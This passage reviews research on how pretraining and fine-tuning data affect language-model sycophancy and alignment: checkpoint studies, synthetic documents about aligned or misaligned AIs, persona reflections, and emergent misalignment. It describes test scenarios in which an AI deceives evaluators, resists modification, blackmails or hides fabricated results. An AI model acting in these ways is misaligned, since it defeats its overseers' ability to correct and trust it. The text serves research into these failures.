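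The experiment shows that the kind of text can matter a great deal even when the amount stays the same. It provides little evidence about dispositions, because none of the nine tests measures how a model treats people. Testing the same models for sycophancy would show whether they learn more of it from forums than from advertisements. Even then, knowing a document's register would only help narrow down which documents express sycophancy, since a forum thread can be full of flattery or insults.

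### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Another method scores each text by the hidden states it produces in a model, without using labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used it in *Don't Blame The Preferences* to look for the source of sycophancy. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so many researchers blame preference alignment, the part of post-training in which a model learns to favour responses that people, or models used in their place, prefer.

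Before examining the data, Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at every released checkpoint of three open model families: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used three published tests, with language models judging the answers:

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then objects to the answer with increasing force, from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
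- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, gives a short biography of a user with a stated view and asks which side the model takes. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and presents posts in which the writer was at fault. The score combines how often the model validates the writer's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

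| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference alignment | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
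| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came after preference alignment, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

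The 92% figure compares levels of sycophancy, and part of each level was already present in the base model. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's sycophancy rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference alignment, and preference alignment accounted for over a third of that rise (7.2 points). This case is the most favourable to the usual explanation, which attributes sycophancy to preference alignment. In most other cases, preference alignment did little or reduced sycophancy.

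Pretraining's role is less clear, because the three tests gave different results for the base models. Social sycophancy rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, while the tendency to abandon correct answers was highest in the base models. The prompt may explain part of that tendency, because base models received the objection followed by the words "Revised Answer:", which encourages a new answer whatever the model would otherwise do. SmolLM3's score fell to 24.5% after midtraining before fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%, so sycophancy did not increase steadily.

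ELEPHANT includes advice written by people, which allows a rough comparison with human behaviour. People validated the asker's feelings in 19% of their answers to the advice questions. The base models did so in 22% to 30%, and the fine-tuned ones in 65% to 84%. The base models' rates loosely fit the prediction that a base model shows a trait about as often as people do. But many of the base models' answers were incoherent, and among the coherent ones the rate was 37% to 47%.

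### Scoring datasets along a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues then tried to measure how strongly each training dataset expresses sycophancy. Like the researchers who built persona vectors, they subtracted one set of hidden states from another. They took 450 items from the opinion test, each with two answers marked A and B. They ran the final model on each item twice, once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the other letter, and recorded the hidden state at that letter. The direction is the average difference,

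*v* = average of (*a*₊ − *a*₋),

where *a*₊ is the hidden state for the agreeing letter and *a*₋ the one for the disagreeing letter. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the items, so that the direction would not simply stand for a letter.

To score a training example *x*, they averaged the model's hidden states over the example's text, using only the assistant's replies in the case of conversations. They subtracted μ, the average for all the training data they had sampled, and measured how far the result pointed along the direction:

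score(*x*) = (*a*(*x*) − μ) · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

An average example scores zero. The samples usually contained up to 400 examples from each fine-tuning dataset and 1,000 documents from each part of the pretraining data.

In SmolLM3, the examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference alignment both had an average sycophancy score of 0.025. The preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). Supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, counting repeated passes, and it included the four highest-scoring datasets in every model family. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning.

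Yet the highest-scoring datasets contain little that a reader would call sycophantic. For OLMo 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people. In one, Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own herd. The other high-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are mostly mathematics and code. For SmolLM3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of summaries, such as one reporting that "Michael is pleased with the progress and agrees" to regular meetings, which describes agreement but doesn't flatter anybody. Yang and colleagues themselves noticed that high-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people.

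The forced choice between letters may be part of the problem. Adding the direction to SmolLM3's hidden states at full strength lowered the probability of the sycophantic letter from 83% to 65%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 57%. Strong steering made models lean towards "Agree", even where siding with the user meant answering "Disagree". On 20 open-ended prompts, adding the direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic, according to a judge, but had little effect on OLMo 3. However, all 20 prompts ended by asking for agreement, so a general tendency to say yes would have produced the same result.

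The scores also seem to depend on who wrote the text. Yang and colleagues found that replies written by Reddit users scored well below both the fine-tuning and the preference data, and they suspect a difference in style. Pretraining text could score low for a similar reason, so its low scores are weak evidence that it contains less sycophancy. The training corpus of Tülu 3's base model isn't public, so the researchers substituted other web and mathematics text. Tülu 3's dataset rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the base model's ranking and the final model's, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3.

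Averages are also hard to compare across training stages, because preference alignment trains on the difference between a preferred response and a rejected one. In all three model families, the preferred responses scored higher on average, so this training did push the models towards whatever the direction represents. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from models that had already been through preference alignment, and could therefore reflect their sycophancy.

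Yang and colleagues say that the scores are "not in and of themselves causally definitive". Nobody has checked how many sycophantic replies a high-scoring dataset contains, so the scores can't be read as counts either. A judge could read a random sample from each dataset, together with the user's messages, and record whether each text shows, describes, quotes or condemns sycophancy. If the summaries of Michael's emails still scored highest but the judge found no flattery in them, the direction would be measuring talk of agreement.

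## Pretraining experiments that add or remove text about AI behaviour

Researchers who write the documents themselves know how many there are, which avoids much of the difficulty of counting how often a trait appears in a corpus. In January 2026, Tice and colleagues used this approach with text about AI systems to test their hypothesis that training on accounts of misbehaving AIs leads a model to misbehave, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is aligned if it acts as its developers intend and misaligned if it pursues other aims.

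### Four models and 4,174 questions

The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All of them went through about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. They differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model kept whatever the web corpus happened to contain.
- For the filtered model, the researchers replaced the documents that their blocklist flagged.
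- A third model had the ordinary corpus plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action.
- A fourth had the ordinary corpus plus the same amount of text in which an AI takes the aligned action.

The synthetic text made up about 1% of the training tokens for the third and fourth models.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals in its developers' specification, even though its own preferences may then disappear. The misaligned choice is to make the successor loyal to the model's values while making it look obedient to evaluators. Misaligned actions in the test usually have some practical appeal, such as gaining power or avoiding modification.

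Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Each question in the first set had its own synthetic documents, on average 2,780 misaligned and 2,815 aligned ones. These were written as research papers, news articles, lectures or film plots about an AI in a situation similar to the question's, and explained why the AI acted as it did and what this implied about its general tendencies. The table gives the share of misaligned choices the base models made on these questions (matched) and on the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own (unmatched).

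| Text about AI in training | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets, so ordinary web text about AI seems to make such choices more likely. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the result doesn't show that stories about bad AIs were responsible. Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering. Doing both reduced the rate of misaligned choices to 4% on each set.

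### One disposition or 2,671 separate lessons?

The aligned documents cut misaligned choices by 36 points on the matched questions and by 34 on the unmatched ones. We would expect this kind of transfer if the model pools evidence about how AIs behave, although it doesn't occur between unrelated facts. The relevant count for every question would then be all 7.5 million aligned documents, and the 2,815 about that situation would add very little.

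The misaligned documents appear to have done the opposite. They raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the matched questions but did not change the rate on the unmatched ones, as though the model had learned each lesson separately. This contrast is uncertain because Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Their error estimates cover only differences between versions of the prompt, so a second training run might have given a different gap.

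The scores are also close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, with each option coming first in half of them, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. A model that guessed on nine-tenths of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would score 45%, the same as the baseline. The model trained with misaligned documents scored 51%, which could mean that it leaned towards misaligned actions on some questions and aligned ones on others, or that it had no preference on any question.

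Other models in the same study, which trained on misaligned documents only late in the process, provide stronger evidence against separate lessons. Their rates on the unmatched questions rose from 40% to 60% and 68%, well above chance and nearly as much as on the matched questions, so the effects of misaligned text can transfer too.

#### How different were the unmatched questions?

"Unmatched" means only that nobody wrote documents for those questions. The matched and unmatched questions both cover deception, power-seeking and other standard topics in AI safety, and the same model wrote both sets. A document about an AI that reports a security flaw instead of using it to keep its access is close to an answer to any question about an AI and a loophole. The trained model may therefore have generalised only to fairly similar questions.

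Models may also be choosing between options by their wording. In the examples from Tice and colleagues, many aligned options concede a drawback with "even though" or "even if", while many misaligned ones give a justification beginning with "since". Synthetic documents in which an AI gives something up for its principles could teach a model to prefer the first pattern, whatever the situation. Rewriting both kinds of option to use the same phrasing would test this.

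Familiarity with multiple-choice questions is a less likely explanation for the main result, because all four models trained on a billion tokens of such questions in midtraining. The format could still have affected the size of the gaps, because the baseline model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, which pulls a score towards 50% regardless of the answers the model would otherwise give.

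Two further results suggest that the transfer had limits. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test of about 8,000 questions. The aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but made little difference to broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the effects on personality.

One midtraining mix contained 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. The novels reduced misaligned choices much less than the aligned documents in the usual midtraining mix did, although those documents came to only 500 million tokens. The novels are mostly plot and scenery, and their situations are rarely like those in the test.

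### Less text, later in training

To find out when the documents matter most, Tice and colleagues trained more models with the documents included only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Both groups trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had it throughout. The table shows the base models' misaligned choices, first on the matched questions and then on the unmatched ones.

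| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45%, 40% | 45%, 40% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9%, 6% | 51%, 40% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6%, 4% | 67%, 60% |
| Extra training at the end | 0.5 billion | 1%, 1% | 74%, 68% |

Models that saw synthetic documents only in midtraining saw a tenth as much synthetic text as models that saw them throughout training, but the effect was larger. Both groups saw the same synthetic mix in midtraining, so forgetting is not the natural explanation. The only difference in synthetic text was the 5 billion tokens that the second group had already seen in pretraining. Among models trained on misaligned documents, the one that saw these extra tokens was 16 points less misaligned on the matched questions than the one that saw the documents only in midtraining. This is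 hard to reconcile with any simple rule in which a disposition grows with the number of documents that express it.

One possible reason is that training on the early documents made the model better at predicting the later ones. Its loss on the later documents would then be lower, so each one would change the parameters less. This is speculation, and with one run per condition, some of the difference could be chance.

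The last two rows have the same amount of synthetic text, but its share rises from 1% of midtraining to half of the extra training. The effect was larger at the higher share in all four comparisons, but the documents also came later, so the experiment can't separate the effects of share and timing.

None of these comparisons gives a dose-response curve, which would require testing several amounts of text at the same stage. The closest evidence comes from checkpoints saved during midtraining. Tice and colleagues report that the models usually reached their final rates fairly early in that stage, and suggest that much less data might have been enough. The first checkpoint came after 8.4 billion tokens, about 84 million of them synthetic. Document lengths given in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which reused part of the midtraining text, imply roughly 20 documents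 per matched question by that point, if the documents were spread evenly across the questions. But the models were also starting to train on multiple-choice questions then, so some of the early change could come from learning to answer in that format.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting interventions later is not always better. Under ordinary sampling, its base models were safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a generation method designed to steer responses towards safer continuations, they did best when the interventions began at the start. The interventions included labelled examples of unsafe text, so the study is not a direct replication, but it suggests that the best timing depends on what researchers add and how they use the model afterwards.

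### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples followed by preference training. The table shows misaligned choices when the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents added | Matched, base model | Matched, after post-training | Unmatched, after post-training |
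|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| Aligned, extra training at the end | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned, extra training at the end | 74% | 43% | 38% |

The gap between the baseline and the model with aligned documents throughout narrowed from 36 points to 24. Under this prompt, the midtraining-only model achieved about 81% of the reduction that came from having aligned documents throughout, compared with 49% when the system prompt contained only instructions for answering. The extra training at the end achieved at least 90% under every prompt.

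The model trained on misaligned documents throughout was the most misaligned of the four main base models. Surprisingly, after post-training it chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline, on both sets of questions and under all four system prompts. Training on many documents about misbehaviour may help a model recognise it, which may make post-training more effective. Tice and colleagues cite research in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. But the models trained on misaligned documents only late showed no such reversal, so exposure alone can't explain it, and Tice and colleagues offer no clear explanation.

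Ordinary training can also produce low scores on this test. Under the same system prompt, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters chose the misaligned action on 8% of the matched questions, slightly less often than the best model in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on fewer than 1%, but on 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures which character a model plays by default, and developers may be able to get the same effect as the aligned documents in other ways. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does.

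The effect persisted after another 730 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice exercises, with the models' rates staying roughly the same as after post-training. However, fine-tuning on harmful advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

### Tests on larger models

OpenAI tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

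The three models ranked in the same order on the two-choice questions as in Tice and colleagues' study, but the gaps between them were smaller, and smaller still on the unmatched questions. The difference mostly disappeared in tests less like the documents. In conversation tests, which covered behaviours including deception and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same on all but two. The aligned copy did better at refraining from blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models carried out multi-step tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

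Both copies with extra documents did at least as well in conversation as the copy without them. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. This resembles the reversal that Tice and colleagues saw, but they saw no reversal when documents were added late, as OpenAI's were. The copy without extra documents wasn't trained on unrelated text in their place, so some of the difference could come from the extra training itself.

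OpenAI's results suggest that the pooling account is less general than it seemed. The documents changed a model's choices in written dilemmas about AI, including new ones, but didn't reliably change its behaviour in conversation or when carrying out tasks. The model, the post-training and the amount of text all differed from the original experiment, so the documents might not be the reason the effect failed to transfer reliably.

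#### Varying the dose

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which the model chooses one of five ships for a trade route. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

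When the motives conflicted in the test, the documents made a large difference. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if the documents were about the charter, and maximised profit 92% of the time if they were about profit. But replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, 2% of the total, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. Across three models, changing the fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining text did.

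The fine-tuning had not erased what the model learned from the documents. Although the model now mostly chose profit, when asked in conversation it still described the charter and said it preferred to follow it, about as often as before. The 164 fine-tuning examples were a better guide to its default behaviour than the 190 million tokens of documents.

Baines and colleagues then tested transfer by fine-tuning on examples involving only five of the seven rules. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. Models without those documents still learned the five demonstrated rules well from fine-tuning.

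Many of the documents showed a model applying the rules. For the two missing rules, the researchers replaced these demonstrations with the same amount of text describing models that follow those rules, and the gains shrank in both models. At least in this invented job, then, a document that describes a behaviour has less effect than one that shows it, so counting them equally would overestimate the effect of the descriptions.

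## Pretraining experiments that spread a persona or a domain style through the corpus

Baines and colleagues wrote documents about one invented job, and Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, tests another approach, which keeps the ordinary web pages in a corpus and attaches one persona's comments to them, so that the same values appear beside recipes, court reports and forum arguments. One of its models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same comments, in equal amount, only at the end.

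### Comments on one document in ten

The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. They then had an open language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write short comments, which they call reflections, on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of those in their 500-billion-token corpus. They chose every document that their safety classifier had flagged as harmful, plus a random sample of unflagged documents with the same total number of tokens. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and together made up 0.55% of the training text.

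Each reflection interrupts a document at a random point and responds only to what came before. It speaks in the first person and cites the relevant articles by number. Suppose a forum post calls refugees vermin. A reflection that followed the researchers' instructions might read:

> I can't read past the word "vermin". It denies these families their dignity (1.1) and invites others to attack them (2.3).

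For a harmless document, the instructions ask for one very short sentence, perhaps "I see nothing at stake in this soup recipe." (Both examples are made up.)

A special marker before each reflection signals the change of speaker, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection, but it can't use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document. The reflection therefore doesn't affect how the model learns the surrounding text.

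### The same reflections, early or late

The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens:

- an untreated model, with no reflections;
- a filtered model, which learned nothing from the documents flagged as harmful;
- an early model, with reflections throughout pretraining;
- a late model, with the same reflections only in midtraining, which replaced roughly the last tenth of pretraining;
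- a double-dose model, which had them throughout pretraining and again in midtraining.

They also trained five smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the persona's values.

The first test measured how well the model follows the constitution, using 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one scenario, the organiser of a composting scheme can share data on how much waste it keeps out of landfill, or hang door tags that shame the households that haven't joined. The model has to choose without seeing the constitution. The second test used moral dilemmas that the training text never targeted. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and can report them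 or hide them to keep the drug available. The score is how often the model chooses a risky action, such as deception. The third test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with something harmful.

The table shows how many percentage points better the early model did than the late and untreated ones.

| Test | Better than late, 1.7B | Better than late, 3B | Better than untreated, 1.7B | Better than untreated, 3B |
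|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constitution questions | 9 | About the same as at 1.7B | 11 | 12 |
| Hard constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Moral dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |

At the larger size, the early model chose the right action on 66.7% of all the constitution questions, compared with 55.2% for the untreated model. On the dilemmas, the late model did no better than the untreated one, even though it had trained on every reflection the early model had.

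Jailbreaks gave a different result. All three models trained on reflections resisted them better than the untreated model did, and the late model did at least as well as the early one at both sizes. The researchers suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that a model learns in post-training. The models refused harmless requests about equally often, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement.

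The double-dose model scored about the same as the early model on constitution questions and dilemmas. The disposition could still depend on the number of exposures, because doubling them also adds little under the logarithmic curve for facts. The late model is stronger evidence against this, because it didn't match the early model on the dilemmas, as it should have if the number of exposures determined the disposition.

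The growth from 4 points to 19 is harder to interpret. The larger run had a bigger model, five times as much text and about five times as many reflections, and any of these could explain it. The smaller models may also have been too weak to show a difference. They scored between 26% and 37% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%. On the dilemmas, they chose a risky action 63% to 67% of the time, and guessing would give more than 50% because both actions are risky in some dilemmas. The researchers trained only one model per recipe at each size, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

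### What changed besides the timing

Packing the same reflections into the final stage made them about ten times as large a share of the text at that point. It also meant the model trained on them at a lower learning rate. This rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, stayed at its peak for most of pretraining and then fell steadily to zero in the last stage. On average, the late model trained on its reflections at about half the peak rate, and the early model at about 95% of it. Late reflections had less time to be forgotten, but each may have changed the model less.

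The late model also learned the documents and the reflections separately. It first trained on the documents without comments. In midtraining it saw them again, but only as context for the reflections it was trained to predict. In a variation at the smaller size, the model saw reflections throughout pretraining but was not trained to predict the harmful documents themselves. Its score on the constitution questions fell almost to that of the untreated model. Early exposure may therefore have worked partly because the model learned each document and its reflection together.

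The document count is also uncertain. The paper's main text says that all the annotated documents were used again in midtraining, but an appendix says that only the harmful ones were. The length of the stage fits the main text better. At 960 sequences per step and one sequence per document, all 51.4 million documents would take about 53,500 steps, and the harmful ones alone would take roughly half that. The stage lasted 72,895 steps, which leaves room for ordinary text.

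A cleaner experiment would concentrate the reflections in several different tenths of pretraining, keeping the learning rate the same and training normally on the documents. So far, the result shows that the same number of reflections can have very different effects, but not that timing caused the whole difference.

### Persona binding

Before post-training, the early and untreated models scored similarly. They got 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference that could easily be chance, and were 2.8 points apart on the dilemmas. After identical post-training, the gaps were 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 on the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues found instead that a gap between base models shrank after post-training.

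The researchers call their explanation persona binding. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, including the persona that writes the reflections. Post-training then has to attach the assistant to that persona. This is a version of the view that post-training selects a character the model can already simulate.

To test this, they repeated post-training with the same prompts but with the original answers from the source datasets, which don't express the persona. After this change, the early model's values no longer gave it a clear advantage on the dilemmas. Changing only the marker before the assistant's replies had little effect, so the content and style of the answers made the difference. Jailbreaks succeeded against the double-dose model 39% of the time after ordinary post-training and 12% after the matched version.

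The matched answers also made the untreated model safer, so some of that improvement did not come from binding. Binding is the extra gain for models that already knew the persona. It was large for the dilemmas and much smaller for constitution questions and jailbreaks. At the smaller size, it did not appear on the dilemmas.

In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, so something learned only from pretraining documents had carried over to the assistant. The untreated model never cited the article, but it had no way of knowing that the article existed. Citing an article by number is also closer to recalling a fact than to acting on a value.

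A document count could thus reflect what a model has learned about a persona without reliably predicting how its assistant behaves. Studies of checkpoints could also miss a persona's effect, since a test of the base model's default behaviour would have found almost nothing here. The base models answered the questions as plain text, perhaps without the marker that introduced the persona in pretraining. EPFL DLAB, the laboratory behind the study, has released the checkpoints, so other researchers could repeat the test with the marker included.

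#### Values and refusals

The values were harder to remove than the refusals. When the researchers edited the models to delete the internal direction associated with refusing, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, but the early model kept its lead on constitution questions and dilemmas. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened every model's values, though the early model still led. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry training largely prevented both effects.

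The early model's advantage was largest on dilemmas about deception, seeking power, violating privacy and gaming a measure of success. But the untreated model made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about whether to accept correction by humans. Counting all the reflections as evidence for a single trait called "alignment" would hide this difference.

The voice of the reflections mattered too. At the smaller model size, the researchers replaced them with third-person comments or short summaries of the documents. Scores on the constitution questions fell close to the untreated model's, even though the number of annotated documents stayed the same. Baines and colleagues similarly found that descriptions of a rule-following model had less effect than demonstrations. However, the differences between these small models are slight, and all their scores are close to chance.

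### Why late text worked in one study and not in the other

In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents late gave most of the benefit of including them throughout, at least under the system prompt that described a helpful and honest assistant. In the other study, adding reflections late gave none of the benefit on the dilemmas. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

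| | Tice and colleagues | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Documents about AIs that choose the aligned action | First-person comments on ordinary web pages |
| Amount when spread throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |
| Amount when late | 0.5 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |
| Main test | Two-choice questions, many with matching documents | Constitution questions and untargeted dilemmas |
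| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.7 and 3 billion parameters |
| Post-training | Ordinary assistant data | Answers in the persona's voice |
| Early benefit also achieved by late text | 81% | None on dilemmas, about a fifth on hard constitution questions, all on jailbreaks |

Model size probably doesn't explain the conflict. The advantage of early reflections grew between the smaller and larger models, so if that trend continued, early exposure should have mattered even more for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The amount of text doesn't explain it either, because the late documents about AI worked with a tenth of the early amount, while the late reflections failed with the full amount.

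A better candidate explanation is how closely the training text resembles the test. The documents about AI described situations close to those in the test. A comment on a forum post does not show how an AI should act when it finds fabricated drug results, so the model has to extend the persona's values to a very different situation. Perhaps text seen late in training is enough for behaviour close to the training examples, but wider transfer needs exposure throughout pretraining.

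The jailbreak result fits this idea, because post-training included harmful requests and showed the assistant how to respond. OpenAI's finding that documents added late changed a model's choices in written dilemmas, but rarely its conduct in conversation, also fits. However, OpenAI had no model that saw the documents early, so early exposure might have failed in the same way.

Post-training may matter just as much. The early reflections gave a clear advantage on the dilemmas only when the assistant's answers matched the persona. With ordinary post-training, as in the other study, the late model would have lost little by missing the early reflections. The late reflections were also at a disadvantage because the learning rate was falling and the model did not train on the documents themselves.

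Swapping the materials would help separate these explanations. Researchers could add equal numbers of the AI documents early or late and test the models on the untargeted dilemmas. They could also write questions about situations like those in the reflections and test whether late exposure is then enough.

### Does the style of a corpus shape a model's personality?

The reflections repeat one set of values in documents of every kind. If dispositions also come from diffuse exposure, text that expresses no particular values might shift them through its style alone. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for this effect by continuing to train Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter base model, separately on 11 collections of text. For example, a "legal analyst" model trained on American court documents, and a "technical communicator" model trained on programming questions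 and code. Each model trained on the same amount of text, about 68.6 million tokens.

The researchers gave every model a 1,000-item personality questionnaire that scores five broad traits from 1 to 5. They also measured five stylistic features in a 200,000-token sample from each collection and predicted how each feature would affect one trait. For instance, they expected commands to make a model more extraverted and a varied vocabulary to make it more open to new ideas. They conclude that the style of the training text causes the differences in personality.

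Their own tables don't support this. The last column below gives the correlations across the 11 models, calculated from the published scores.

| Feature of the text | Trait | Predicted relation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | 0.34 |
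| Variation in emotional tone | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

With only 11 models, a correlation must be above about 0.6 or below about -0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None of the five is close to that, and three have the wrong sign.

Wang and colleagues explain some of the exceptions by combining features. They argue that long sentences make a model conscientious only when the vocabulary is repetitive, which fits the models trained on legal and philosophical text and on novels with Wikipedia. But the "health advisor" scored highest on conscientiousness, and its training text had long sentences and the second most varied vocabulary. With five features, five traits and 11 models, it is easy to find a combination that fits a few cases.

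The trait scores may be mostly noise. A model that answered at random on a five-point scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama model averaged between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. If each trait had about 200 questions, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of about 0.13 points. The 11 models' extraversion scores ranged only from 2.91 to 3.16.

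Extraversion shifted more consistently, with all 11 models scoring lower than the original (an average of 3.03, compared with 3.33). The style of any one domain is unlikely to explain a drop shared by models trained on court documents, novels and program code. Further training of any kind may have moved the answers towards the middle of the scale, or the original model may have scored high by chance.

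The indices therefore do not explain the models' scores. The collections also differed in subject, format and purpose, so even a strong correlation between the scores and sentence length or the frequency of commands could have had several causes. To isolate the effect of commands, researchers could rewrite a single collection with more commands and the same content, then train several models on each version.

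## Cases where few documents change behaviour broadly

A few thousand training examples about one subject can change how a model behaves on many others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn dispositions only from examples spread across many contexts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

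*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two of that study's controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material, which gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing it. Counting documents that contain insecure code would therefore not predict the effect.

Betley and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly, which they call weird generalization. A model fine-tuned on outdated names for bird species behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

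### The same number of examples, different results

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably emergent misalignment occurs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They point out that the original study's rate of about 20% came from eight questions selected for their interesting results, while the rate on its 48 preregistered questions was 6%. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and obedience, and compared how models completed them after training on insecure or secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of 12 open models, two became misaligned in both training runs and three others in one. The two that did so in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

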